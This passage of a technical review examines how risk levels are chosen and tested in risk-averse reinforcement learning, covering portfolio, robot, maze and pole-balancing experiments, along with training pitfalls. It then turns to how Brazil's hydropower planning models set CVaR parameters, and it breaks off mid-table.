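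Moghimi and Ku trained agents on a simulated trading task in which the price of one asset keeps returning to a long-run average. They used an exponential spectral risk measure, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and gives them exponentially decreasing weights. A parameter sets how fast the weights fall. They trained agents at several values of this parameter and scored each agent over the whole range. They also trained a second set with the nested version of the measure, which applies at every step instead of once per episode. Each set did well on its own kind of objective, but at higher levels of risk aversion the nested agents had lower average returns. How much average return falls as risk aversion rises therefore depends on which version of the measure is used.

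### How much of the change comes from the risk level

In the portfolio experiment, the agent with ω = 1 maximises the mean return, as does TD3+BC, the standard algorithm the method builds on. The new method adds a network that learns the full distribution of returns, and it tracks accumulated reward. Any difference between the two agents therefore comes from these additions and not from risk aversion, which makes the comparison a useful control.

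In the training period, the standard algorithm has a CVaR of 1.2 and the new method has 6.9 at ω = 1. This 5.7-point difference is larger than the 4.6 points gained by then lowering ω from 1.0 to 0.6. In the test period, the standard algorithm and the new method at ω = 1 have almost the same CVaR, 0.8 and 0.9. A researcher who compared only a standard risk-neutral agent with a new risk-averse one would have credited the whole difference between them to risk aversion.

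Most of the other experiments by Moghimi and Ku have this simpler design. One simulates HIV treatment, in which the agent chooses doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days. The others use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with random penalties for risky movement. HalfCheetah, for example, has a 10% chance of losing 70 points on each step that it runs too fast. The table compares the risk-averse method with the standard algorithm it is built on, either TD3 or its offline version, TD3+BC. Figures are averages over five seeds.

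| Task | Mean, risk-neutral | Mean, risk-averse | CVaR, risk-neutral | CVaR, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment, online | 71.7 | 100.3 | 44.6 ± 5.4 | 53.8 ± 10.2 |
| HalfCheetah, online | 82.2 | 97.7 | 76.4 ± 4.9 | 93.3 ± 2.7 |
| Hopper, online | 100.1 | 101.2 | 95.3 ± 5.8 | 99.1 ± 6.2 |
| Walker2D, online | 82.3 | 97.2 | 67.0 ± 11.7 | 93.6 ± 10.7 |
| HIV treatment, offline | 71.8 | 76.0 | 37.3 ± 2.4 | 43.7 ± 1.7 |
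| HalfCheetah, offline | 52.8 | 52.8 | 43.2 ± 2.6 | 38.6 ± 13.1 |
| Hopper, offline | 68.3 | 54.2 | 56.6 ± 14.6 | 43.4 ± 3.9 |
| Walker2D, offline | 86.3 | 88.7 | 69.8 ± 20.5 | 81.9 ± 4.5 |

In all four online tasks, the risk-averse agent has the higher mean return. The risk-neutral agents must therefore have failed to find their best policies, because no policy has a higher mean return than the risk-neutral optimum. The new machinery may have helped the risk-averse agents. Their objective may also have helped, since an agent that focuses on its failures may learn faster how to avoid them. In HalfCheetah, the penalty for running too fast averages 7 points per step, so a well-trained risk-neutral agent would also slow down if the extra speed earned less than that.

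These results are encouraging for someone who wants a better agent, but they provide little evidence about how much average return a policy loses by being more cautious. In the exact calculations, a more cautious policy had to give up some average return. In these four tasks, caution doesn't appear to lower average return because the baseline agent still had room to improve.

### The same level helps one task and hurts another

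All the MuJoCo agents used α = 0.2 and ω = 0.2. Offline, this setting raised the CVaR by 12 points in Walker2D but lowered it by 13 points in Hopper, where the mean also fell by 14. In HalfCheetah, the average CVaR fell by about 5 points, with a large spread. In the portfolio task, the same setting gave the best CVaR of the training period.

The choice of algorithm matters as well. Moghimi and Ku added their objective to a second offline algorithm, AWAC. In HalfCheetah, the CVaR rose from 36.5 to 47.6, whereas with TD3+BC it had fallen at the same risk level. In Hopper, it fell with both. Online, a version of their method with randomised actions had a lower mean in Walker2D than its risk-neutral counterpart, 90.4 against 97.2, and practically the same CVaR. They count this case among the improvements, but their figures do not support that.

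For Hopper, they suggest that the agent estimates the lower part of the return distribution less accurately because it has fewer samples there. The risk-averse objective puts most of its weight on this part. If that is right, the best risk level depends on how much data the agent has about bad outcomes, and a level that works well with a large dataset may be too risk-averse for a small one.

### A dataset can limit how cautious an agent becomes

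In the test period, a portfolio always split equally among shares, gold and cash had a mean score of 89.0 and a CVaR of 40.8. It beat the agents trained at ω = 0.2 and ω = 0 on both measures. Its largest fall from a peak was 3.6%, compared with 15.3% for the best of the six agents.

No value of ω led to this portfolio. Moghimi and Ku explain that the recorded trades came from an agent that traded aggressively for high returns, so the data contain few examples of spreading money evenly. An offline method avoids actions that the data do not cover because it cannot check their outcomes. An offline agent may therefore respond weakly to its risk level because the data lack more cautious behaviour for it to copy.

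The dataset probably also kept the agents from giving up on investing. If every fixed mix of shares and gold loses money on average in its worst fifth of quarters, which is likely, then holding only cash has the best CVaR of any fixed mix. An agent with ω = 0 that could trade freely might well end up holding only cash, much as the cliff agent stays in its corner. But the agents in this experiment lost up to a quarter of their value at some point in the test period, so they were still invested.

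### Two levels with identical results

A sweep can also show no response to the risk level. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-wheeled robot to reach as many goals as possible within 1,000 steps. The robot has to steer around ten obstacles and should stay out of ten restricted areas. They applied CVaR to costs at levels of 0.9 and 0.95, which correspond to α = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

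Over 100 test episodes, the agents trained at both risk levels reached 448 goals. A version that penalised the average violation cost instead of the CVaR reached 329, and a version with no safety term reached 239. The average cost of entering restricted areas or hitting obstacles was 0.05 ± 0.01 at both risk levels, the same as for the version with no safety term. Penalising the CVaR therefore increased the number of goals reached but did not lower the average violation cost.

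Enwerem and colleagues note that the costs in a batch of experience can have a light tail, with hardly any extreme values. The average of the worst tenth is then close to the average of the worst twentieth, so the objectives at α = 0.1 and α = 0.05 are nearly the same. This is one possible reason for similar results at the two levels, so the similarity doesn't establish that a designer can safely choose either one.

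The form of the training loss suggests another explanation. It has two parts:

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × (CVaR of violation costs − threshold)².

A network learns by changing its weights to lower the loss. The prediction error depends on those weights, but the second part of the loss uses violation costs already stored in the agent's experience. Changing the weights does not change these costs, so the second part has no gradient and does not affect the update. If the code follows the formula, α = 0.1 and α = 0.05 would train the same network, and the advantage over the other two versions would have to come from something else, such as a luckier training run. The experiment's five seeds are for evaluation, with 20 episodes each, so they do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

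Enwerem and colleagues recommend α = 0.05 for safety-critical tasks because it gave a lower risk loss during training, but their test results give no reason to prefer it. They also describe a level of 0.5 as risk-neutral. By their own definition, the risk-neutral level is 0, and a level of 0.5 averages the worst half of the costs.

### A pendulum that needs little caution

The best evidence against a strong effect of the risk level comes from an older experiment with entropic risk. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. The agent earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. All agents trained with a pole of length 0.5, and the tests used lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 to measure how well a policy copes with a changed system.

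The sweep covered β from −0.01 to 0.01, with ten runs per setting. (The paper uses the opposite sign, so its negative values are positive here.) The risk-averse agents were more stable across pole lengths than the others. The exact value of β hardly mattered among the risk-averse agents, and Noorani and colleagues conclude that any small risk-averse value is roughly good enough.

Every agent in Noorani and colleagues' sweep was at most mildly risk-averse. Rewards are discounted by 1% per step, so a perfect episode has a return of 86.6 and an episode in which the pole falls after ten steps has a return of 9.6. At β = 0.01, the entropic score gives the failed episode about 2.2 times the weight of the perfect one. At β = 0.001, the ratio is 1.08, which is almost risk-neutral. Noorani and colleagues leave larger values of β for other work.

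They did use β = 0.1, but with a simpler learning algorithm, REINFORCE. At that β, the failed episode has more than 2,000 times the weight of the perfect one. At the original pole length, neither the mean nor the CVaR differed much from the risk-neutral agent's. The flat result is more convincing because it extends to a risk level that would be extreme in many tasks.

One should also expect this from the task, because a policy that always keeps the pole up for 200 steps gets the highest possible return in every episode. That policy is optimal at every risk level, so there are no breakpoints between competing policies. Balancing a pole involves no choice between a fast route and a safe one, unlike the cliff walks and most of the problems for which someone would want a risk-averse agent.

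Some of the benefits probably have little to do with risk aversion. Risk-seeking agents, with negative β, also learned faster than risk-neutral ones and were somewhat more robust to changes in the pole. In a second task, swinging up a double pendulum, both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents had a better CVaR at α = 0.1 than the risk-neutral agent. If moving β in either direction helps, the exponential form of the learning rule is a more likely cause than risk aversion. Noorani and colleagues also point to the formula, which they note has a built-in correction that ordinary REINFORCE lacks.

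### Safe agents that do little of the task

In the grid world of Marthe and colleagues, an agent with β = 10 stopped trying to reach the goal. None of the trained agents described so far gave up on its goal. The closest case is in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025), where agents maximise the mean reward while keeping the CVaR of a safety cost below a limit. The agents were simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which each step that breaks a safety rule has a cost of 1.

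Lee and colleagues set the risk level at α = 0.3. They apply the measure to the costs of individual steps, so α refers to the worst 30% of time steps, not the worst 30% of episodes. The table compares their agents with agents trained by PPO, a standard algorithm, without a safety constraint. The figures are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Violations per episode, unconstrained | Violations, constrained | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, constrained |
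|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

In all four tasks the constrained agent broke no safety rules. Its reward more than doubled in Push but fell by 35% in Circle, 38% in Goal and 89% in Button.

The limit on the CVaR in these tasks was zero. If a robot breaks the rules in a fraction p of its steps, the CVaR of the cost is p/α when p is below α, and 1 otherwise, so it is zero only if p is zero. At every α, including α = 1, the constraint therefore requires the robot never to break a rule. With perfect training, the choice of α would make no difference in these four tasks, so a stricter constraint does not explain the collapse in Button at α = 0.3.

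The level can still affect training. In the method of Lee and colleagues, a violation reduces the reward by λ/α when an auxiliary variable is at its starting value of zero. The multiplier λ grows as long as the agent violates the constraint. At α = 0.3 the deduction is 3.3λ, and at α = 0.05 it would be 20λ. A low α penalizes early mistakes much more, perhaps before the agent has learned how to earn any reward.

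This fits the reason Lee and colleagues give for their choice: they wanted enough risk control to avoid violations "while keeping the problem solvable". They report no results at other risk levels, although they list the alternatives they tried for other settings, such as batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 trajectories and step sizes from 0.001 to 0.0000001. Their wording suggests that lower risk levels made the problem too hard, but without results we cannot tell at what level this happens.

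In a second group of tasks, α does affect what the constraint requires. Walking and running robots had to keep the average speed of their fastest 30% of steps below half the top speed of an unconstrained agent. A lower α would apply the limit to a smaller share of the fastest steps, so a robot with an uneven gait would have to slow down overall. Lee and colleagues report that the trained robots moved forward more cautiously and earned increasingly stable rewards, but they again report results for only one risk level.

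### How researchers choose the level

The table below puts the main comparisons side by side, with all levels converted to the convention used for α and β above.

| Study and task | Risk measure | Levels | Runs | Mean result | Tail or violations | Response to more aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moghimi and Ku, portfolio, training period | Mean and CVaR, α = 0.2 | ω = 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | Several seeds | 93.9 at ω = 1, 80.3 at 0.2, 80.8 at 0 | CVaR 6.9 ± 3.1, 28.6 ± 24.4, 22.7 ± 48.0 | Not monotone |
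| Moghimi and Ku, portfolio, test period | Same | Same | Several seeds | 99.2 at ω = 1, 84.5 at 0.2, 87.4 at 0 | CVaR 0.9 ± 1.7, 30.7 ± 15.9, 33.2 ± 40.6 | Monotone for CVaR, not for the mean |
| Moghimi and Ku, Hopper, offline | Mean and CVaR, α = 0.2 | Risk-neutral and ω = 0.2 | 5 seeds | 68.3 and 54.2 | CVaR 56.6 ± 14.6 and 43.4 ± 3.9 | Worse, but only two points |
| Enwerem and colleagues, robot navigation | CVaR of violation costs | α = 0.1 and 0.05 | 5 evaluation seeds | 448 goals at both | Violation cost 0.05 ± 0.01 at both | Flat |
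| Noorani and colleagues, pole balancing | Entropic | β from −0.01 to 0.01 | 10 runs | Little difference | More stable when β is positive | Flat among positive values |
| Lee and colleagues, Button | CVaR limit on step costs | α = 0.3 only | Last 10 episodes | Reward 2.58, against 24.29 without a limit | 0 violations, against 150.76 | Unknown |

No risk level is best across all these tasks, but the studies barely test for one, because only the portfolio sweep reports results for more than two levels of aversion in the same task. In that sweep, the useful range is narrow. Agents behave much alike from ω = 1.0 to 0.4, so a designer who tried only 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 would have concluded that the objective has little effect. The tail improves substantially at 0.2, but at 0 the results vary too much between seeds to be reliable.

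The levels also differ between tasks within the same paper. Moghimi and Ku use α = 0.1 and ω = 0.4 for HIV treatment but α = 0.2 and ω = 0.2 for the robots. They say they put more emphasis on risk aversion for HIV because medical treatment is more random and has higher stakes. The HIV setting is more averse in that it gives each outcome in the worst tenth 6.4 times its normal weight, while the robot setting gives each outcome in the worst fifth 4.2 times its normal weight. But the HIV setting also leaves 36% of the total weight on outcomes outside its tail, compared with 16% for the robots, so an agent that can gain a lot in good episodes may take more risks under the objective that was meant to be more cautious.

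Noorani and colleagues show results for pole balancing at β = 0.1 with one algorithm and β = 0.001 with another, a hundredfold difference. For the double pendulum, the values are 0.1 and 0.01. They state that they did not optimise β, although they chose the best learning rates from the learning curves.

None of the four papers describes searching over risk levels and keeping the best result for each task. But three of them say little or nothing about how they chose their levels, so a reader cannot tell whether a reported level was the first one tried or the best of many. An unreported search would favor the risk-averse method, because the comparison is usually with a risk-neutral agent, which has no risk level to adjust. If researchers try ten levels and report only the best, the risk-averse method gets ten chances to beat the baseline's single result.

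Copying a level from a published experiment is risky for the same reason, and because a given α can refer to different things in different experiments. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, α = 0.3 refers to the worst 30% of steps, not episodes. A robot that crashes in one episode out of ten and otherwise drives perfectly may have very few bad steps.

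## How much of the variation comes from training

Changing the risk level may change both the best policy and how hard it is to find. If agents trained at α = 0.2 and α = 0.05 behave differently, the experimenter has to work out how much of the difference comes from the objective rather than from training.

### Few episodes in the tail

The usual way to train an agent for CVaR is a policy gradient. The agent runs N episodes, and the algorithm adjusts the policy slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. At level α, the calculation uses only the worst αN episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, that is 50 at α = 0.05 and 10 at α = 0.01.

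Real experiments often use much smaller batches. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, collect 400 episodes per update, so their agents learn from 20 of them at α = 0.05 and from 4 at α = 0.01. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, collect 20 episodes per update, which leaves 2 to learn from at α = 0.1.

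Rare disasters add to the problem. If a disaster happens in 1% of episodes, a batch of 100 contains none 37% of the time. Take the earlier choice between a safe 4 and a risky action that loses 20 with probability 1% and pays 10 otherwise. An agent that tries the risky action 100 times would estimate its score as follows:

| Disasters in 100 episodes | Chance | Estimated CVaR, α = 0.05 | Estimated entropic score, β = 0.17 |
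|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 4 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 18% | −2 | 1.5 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −8 or lower | −0.4 or lower |

The true scores are 4 and 4.3, so both levels are close to a breakpoint, and the agent's choice depends mostly on luck. With 100 episodes, the standard error is 0.3 for the mean of the risky action and about 6 for its CVaR. To estimate the CVaR as precisely as the mean, the agent would need 400 times as many episodes.

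If every agent in a sweep uses the same batch size, the more risk-averse agents get noisier updates because fewer episodes fall in the tail. This fits Moghimi and Ku's portfolio experiment, where results varied more between seeds as risk aversion increased. An experimenter can keep 20 episodes in the tail by collecting 100 episodes per update at α = 0.2, 400 at α = 0.05 and 2,000 at α = 0.01, but training the more risk-averse agents then takes far more episodes.

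### Why learning can stop altogether

The second problem comes from the formula for the gradient, so more episodes do not fix it. Each tail episode gets a weight equal to its return minus the return at the edge of the tail. This weight is never positive, so the update can make the actions of bad episodes less likely but never directly reinforces the actions of good ones. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

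If all the returns in the tail are identical, every weight is zero and the policy does not change. The next batch then comes from the same policy and will probably give the same result. This can easily happen early in training, when most episodes fail in the same way.

Greenberg and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of escape. Suppose the worst fraction b of returns are identical and b is larger than α. The probability that learning resumes within n updates is at most

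n × exp(−2N(b − α)²).

With b = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million. A larger batch lowers this bound, because the agent escapes only when a batch's estimate of where the tail ends is far off.

The bound also depends on α. At α = 0.2 it no longer rules out an escape, and once α exceeds b, the tail contains different returns and the gradient is no longer stuck at zero. In a sweep over α, agents could therefore learn the task above a certain level and fail below it. On a graph this would look just like a breakpoint, even if the best policy were the same at every level.

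### Different policies at the same α

The Guarded Maze, a test problem from the same paper, shows how much training alone can change the result. The agent earns 16 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. When the guard is there, the agent loses a random amount, 32 on average. The long path avoids the zone.

At α = 0.05, the objective clearly favours the long path. An agent that reaches the goal this way gets at least −16, and one that wanders until the end gets −32. On the short path, the payment averages about 76 in the worst twentieth of episodes, so the CVaR is below −60. Greenberg and colleagues trained agents at this level in four ways, and added a risk-neutral agent for comparison:

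| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral gradient | Short path |
| Plain CVaR gradient | Does not learn the long path |
| CVaR gradient, harder conditions sampled more often | Does not learn the long path |
| CVaR gradient, α lowered gradually from 1 | Short path |
| Both changes together | Long path |

With the plain gradient, up to half of the episodes in a batch took the long path, but none of them was among the worst 5%. In most updates, all the worst episodes had a return of exactly −32, so the gradient was zero. Lowering α gradually removed this obstacle, but the agent learned the short path while it was still nearly risk-neutral and kept to it afterwards. That policy has a lower CVaR than wandering around, even though the agent was supposed to maximise CVaR. Only the combined method, called CeSoR, found the policy that maximises CVaR.

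All four risk-averse agents had the same nominal risk level, α = 0.05. The plain agent gave up on the maze because its training failed, although its result alone could suggest that this risk level makes agents too timid to finish. In the cliff world of Marthe and colleagues, by contrast, giving up on the goal was the best policy for the agent's objective at β = 10.

Plain CVaR training can also produce too much caution. In a task where the agent rents servers to handle user requests, the risk-neutral agent kept 4 servers by default. The CeSoR agent kept 5 and added more at peak times, while the plain CVaR agent kept 8 at all times and had a worse CVaR than the CeSoR agent. In a driving task at α = 0.01, CeSoR lowered the CVaR cost by 28% relative to the other agents, and the plain CVaR agent had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral one. But CeSoR requires the experimenter to control how often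 difficult conditions occur, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere.

### Mixture policies and quantile gradients

Two later methods do not need this control. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that many tasks call for caution only in some states. A driver on an empty road can drive like anyone else. Their agent mixes two policies:

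w(s) × adjustable policy + (1 − w(s)) × risk-neutral policy,

where the weight w(s) depends on the state s. The risk-neutral part learns from every episode. It also reaches the goal often enough that the returns in the tail are no longer all the same.

One test of the mixture policy used a smaller maze at α = 0.1, with 50 episodes per update and ten seeds. One square on the short path adds noise with a standard deviation of 30. The plain gradient was zero most of the time, and the agent never learned a reasonable policy. The mixture learned the long path, and it relied on its adjustable part mainly near the start, where the two paths separate. However, it was given the optimal policy as its risk-neutral part. It had to learn this part in two simulated robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant. At α = 0.2, with three tail episodes per update, the mixture moved away from a region with noisy rewards,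 while the plain agent stayed close to its starting point.

The method suits problems where the cautious and risk-neutral policies agree in most states. It can fail if the risk-neutral part is trained first and then frozen. When Luo and colleagues did this in a moon-landing task, they got a poor risk-averse policy, perhaps because the frozen network had rarely been trained on the states that a cautious agent needs.

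CVaR equals the average of the values at risk at levels from 0 to α, so Luo and Delage train on a weighted sum of the CVaR and this average without changing the objective. This improves learning because value at risk has a step-by-step recursion that uses all the data, including the good episodes.

They compared methods in three tasks with 20 episodes per update and ten seeds:

| Task | Plain CVaR gradient | Return capping | Quantile gradient |
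|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, α = 0.1 | Fails | High return, long path only in some runs | Long path, learned quickly |
| Moon landing, α = 0.2 | Learns slowly | High return, less consistent in avoiding the noisy side | Lands almost always on the quiet side |
| Pendulum, α = 0.2 | Cautious but slow | High return, does not reliably avoid the noisy region | High return and cautious |

Return capping lowers any return above a fixed cap to that cap, and then maximises the mean. The right cap is the value at risk of the best policy, which is normally unknown, so the experimenter has to choose a cap, and that choice in effect sets the risk level, whatever α is reported. For the pendulum, Luo and Delage chose 230 from four candidates, although a perfect episode earns 300. Ten steps in the noisy region add a standard deviation of only about 32, so an otherwise perfect agent could spend some time there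 and rarely fall below 230. This may partly explain why the capped agent was not more careful.

The quantile method did best in all three tasks, but Luo and Delage leave open whether it always converges. In the landing and pendulum tasks, they reduced the weight on the ordinary CVaR gradient to zero during training, using a different schedule for each task. Anyone sweeping α with this method would have to check that one schedule works equally well at every α.

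### Exponential weights

Entropic objectives use every episode, but with very unequal weights, proportional to exp(−βX) for a return of X. A common measure of how many equally weighted episodes a weighted sample is worth is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For normally distributed returns with standard deviation σ, this comes to about N × exp(−β²σ²). With 1,000 episodes and σ = 10:

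| β | Effective number of episodes |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 779 |
| 0.1 | 368 |
| 0.2 | 18 |
| 0.3 | Less than 1 |

At β = 0.3 the formula no longer gives a meaningful count, and the worst few episodes almost entirely determine the update. Halving α halves the number of episodes a CVaR agent learns from, whereas doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 here cuts the effective number by a factor of 20. In a sweep over β, training can therefore go from reliable to useless within a short range.

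The limited range of computer arithmetic also causes problems. Many methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how well the agent will do from each state. In the entropic case, a simple critic predicts exp(−β × return). At β = 1, a return of 100 becomes about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, close to the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so the critic's errors and gradients are practically zero. For a risk-seeking agent with β = −1, the same return becomes about 3 × 10⁴³, which is too large to represent.

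In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) had the critic predict the exponent instead, rescaled the gradients within each batch, and clipped extreme values. They tested both critics on balancing a pole, at β values of 1, 0.1, −0.1 and −1. The simple critic led to an optimal policy at only one of these values, and the new critic led to one at all four.

This experiment separates the effects of training from those of the objective better than any of the sweeps in the previous section, because the best policy for balancing a pole is the same at every β. Any differences between the four settings must therefore come from training.

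In a pendulum task with a noisy region, an agent trained with the new method avoided the region at β = 1 and preferred it at β = −1, with high returns in both cases over five seeds. An earlier method with an exponential critic got low returns and showed no clear risk preference. The new method also beat the earlier one in three robot tasks with ten seeds each. Granados and Pacheco caution that the new method may still be unstable in some settings and that β needs tuning for each task.

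It is less clear whether training explains one of their results. In a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff, an agent that used a table of values instead of a network could not reach the goal at β = 10. They attribute this to the exploding values. But each step has a penalty of 1, a fall has a penalty of 10 and the discount factor is 0.85, so wandering forever without falling gives a total discounted penalty of at most 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7, which is less than the penalty for an immediate fall. A very cautious agent might therefore be right to stay away from the cliff and never reach the goal, as in the exact calculation by Marthe and colleagues. Solving this grid exactly, which has only 100 states, would show whether that is the optimal policy at β = 10.

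### When α is not the level that the agent optimises

Some methods also optimise something other than the CVaR of the whole return. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of future returns for each action. A popular shortcut is to choose, at each step, the action whose remaining return has the best CVaR at α. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that in general this rule does not produce the best policy for either static or nested CVaR.

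In one of their counterexamples, an episode has an 80% chance of paying 1 and ending immediately. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure 0.01 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 80% and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so an agent following the rule takes the sure 0.01, and the whole episode has a CVaR of 0.01. If the agent took the gamble, only 4% of all episodes would pay nothing. The worst tenth of episodes would then be 40% zeros and 60% ones, for a CVaR of 0.6.

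The per-step rule fails because only a fifth of all episodes reach the choice. The worst tenth of all episodes is half of that fifth, so the right level for the choice is 0.5, not 0.1. The breakpoint between the two actions is at α ≈ 0.040 for the whole return, but the per-step rule switches at α ≈ 0.202. A sweep with this rule would put the breakpoint five times too high, and more training would not correct it.

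The per-step rule can choose differently from nested CVaR. Suppose the agent must choose before the episode begins between a sure 0.01 and the whole two-stage gamble. Nested CVaR uses the worst case at each stage, which gives the gamble a value of 0, so the agent takes the 0.01. The per-step rule uses the CVaR of the full distribution, which is 0.6, so the agent takes the gamble. The rule agrees with the nested objective in the first example and with the static one in the second, so in a larger problem its α may correspond to neither.

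Lim and Malik propose returning to the shortfall target from the first section. The agent subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives and picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall. Their guarantee covers problems where some optimal policy needs no memory, and they leave open whether the method converges. Luo and colleagues tried both the per-step rule and this correction on moon landing at α = 0.1. Neither learned a reasonable policy, even though the correction is closer to the right objective.

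*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that most policy gradient methods for CVaR also search only among policies without memory. In the example with two coins from the first section, the best policy without memory switches once, from the sure payment to the gamble at α ≈ 0.83, while the best policy with memory switches at α ≈ 0.42 and α ≈ 0.92. The restriction changes the number and positions of the breakpoints even if the agent learns perfectly.

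### What a sweep needs

Before attributing a behaviour to a risk level, an experimenter needs to know which behaviour is optimal at that level. In small problems, an exact solution shows this. In large ones, the next best thing is a strong baseline with the same network, data and tuning effort but a neutral risk level. Tasks in which the best policy does not depend on the risk level are also a useful check, because if agents trained at different levels behave differently in them, the training method is responsible. Balancing a pole is one such task. Others are the moon landing and robot tasks in which two options differ only in zero-mean noise, since avoiding the noise is best at every α below 1.

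The more results vary between seeds, the more seeds are needed to compare settings. In the portfolio sweep, the difference in training-period CVaR between ω = 0.4 and ω = 0.2 was 14.2 points. With five seeds per setting, the standard error of that difference would be about 13 points. It would take about 17 seeds per setting to bring the standard error down to half the difference.

It also helps to show each run separately. If six of ten agents take the long path at some risk level and four take the short one, the long path's average rate is 60%, even though no single agent takes it 60% of the time. Near a breakpoint, agents trained with different seeds can learn different paths, so averaging over seeds can make an abrupt switch look like a smooth curve.

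Every agent should also be scored at risk levels other than its own. As the portfolio sweep showed, an agent can score worse at its own level than an agent trained at another level, in which case the difference between the two is not evidence about the objective. This check cannot detect a failure that all the agents share, such as never learning the long path in a maze.

Finally, the tests need enough bad episodes. If a disaster occurs in 1% of episodes, it takes 299 test episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 2,500 to estimate its frequency with a relative standard error of 20%. A test with 100 episodes estimates CVaR at α = 0.05 from only the five worst. The test episodes should also be separate from those used to choose the policy, because an experimenter who keeps the saved policy with the best estimated CVaR will tend to pick one whose worst episodes were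 mild by chance.

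## How risk levels were set in hydropower planning and bank regulation

Brazil's power authorities test a range of risk levels before choosing one, and their choice affects how much fuel the country burns and what its electricity costs. Most of the power system's electricity comes from rivers, so the operator must constantly decide how much water to release and how much to save by running thermal plants.

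### How the planning models value water

The main planning model, NEWAVE, looks several years ahead in monthly steps. Two others, DECOMP and DESSEM, use its results to plan the coming weeks and the next day. NEWAVE works backwards through the months and estimates the future cost of ending each month with a given amount of stored water. Since 2013 it has minimised

(1 − λ) × mean cost + λ × CVaR of cost at level α,

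where the CVaR covers the most expensive fraction α of inflow scenarios. The weight λ does the opposite job to ω in Moghimi and Ku's portfolio experiment, so a higher λ means more caution. The authorities write the two numbers as a pair of percentages, such as (15,40) for α = 15% and λ = 40%.

Suppose a stored megawatt-hour of water will save R$50 of fuel next month in 85% of scenarios and R$600 in the driest 15%. Its mean value is R$132.50. At (15,40), the CVaR part counts only the dry scenarios, so the water is worth 0.6 × 132.50 + 0.4 × 600 = R$319.50. A thermal plant with a fuel cost of R$300 per megawatt-hour should run, because the water it saves is worth more than its fuel. At (15,30), the water is worth R$273 and the plant should stay off. The decision changes at λ ≈ 36%.

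A more risk-averse policy burns more fuel now and keeps more water in the reservoirs. It also raises the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour), which is the basis of the spot price.

NEWAVE uses nested risk, so α = 15% refers to the worst 15% of scenarios in one monthly step, not the driest 15% of multi-year periods. With λ = 100% and α = 25%, only four monthly steps would concentrate all the weight on 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.4% of the possible paths. The official reports warn about this effect, but α is still chosen as a percentage of the scenarios in one step.

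### Five pairs since 2013

CT PMO/PLD (2026), a technical committee run by the grid operator and the electricity market's clearing house, lists every pair used so far. The fourth column of the table shows the result of applying each pair to the example above.

| In force from | α | λ | Value of stored water in the example | Other changes to the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 50% | 25% | R$153 | CVaR replaces a minimum-storage curve |
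| May 2017 | 50% | 40% | R$166 | Single cost for all power shortages, two months earlier |
| January 2020 | 50% | 35% | R$161 | Minimum storage levels, new sampling of inflows |
| January 2023 | 25% | 35% | R$219 | New inflow model |
| January 2025 | 15% | 40% | R$320 | Hybrid version of NEWAVE |

Every new pair came with another change or soon after one, so later changes in prices or reservoirs cannot show the effect of the risk level alone. The best evidence comes from simulations.

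The first pair was a response to a problem with prices. When reservoirs ran low, the government could order the use of thermal plants that the models had not scheduled. The spot price did not include the cost of these orders, but the water they saved lowered later prices. In March 2013, the national energy policy council told CPAMP, a commission of government bodies and sector institutions, to build risk aversion into the models.

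About 60 specialists tested the options, and CPAMP's *Desenvolvimento, implementação e testes de validação das metodologias para internalização de mecanismos* (2013) reports the results. CPAMP shortlisted three CVaR pairs, (50,25), (25,25) and (20,20), and two versions of a rule that penalises low storage. For each option, it divided the extra fuel cost by the reduction in the expected cost of power shortages. The pair (50,25) had the best ratio in five of six test cases and the second best in the other. According to CPAMP's *Ata de Reunião* (2013), the members chose this pair by consensus on 19 July 2013, citing computing time and the balance between security and cost.

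The ratio measures how much shortage an option avoids per unit of fuel, but not how much shortage is worth avoiding. It also tends to favour mild options, because the first steps of caution usually prevent the most shortage per unit of fuel. The mildest of the three CVaR pairs was (50,25). CPAMP describes the shortlisted options as avoiding equivalent shortage costs, which would reduce the bias towards mild options.

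One of the test cases shows what the choice involved. The figures are for the Southeast region in a ten-year expansion plan:

| Year | Marginal cost per MWh, no risk aversion | (50,25) | (20,20) | Shortage risk, no risk aversion | (50,25) | (20,20) |
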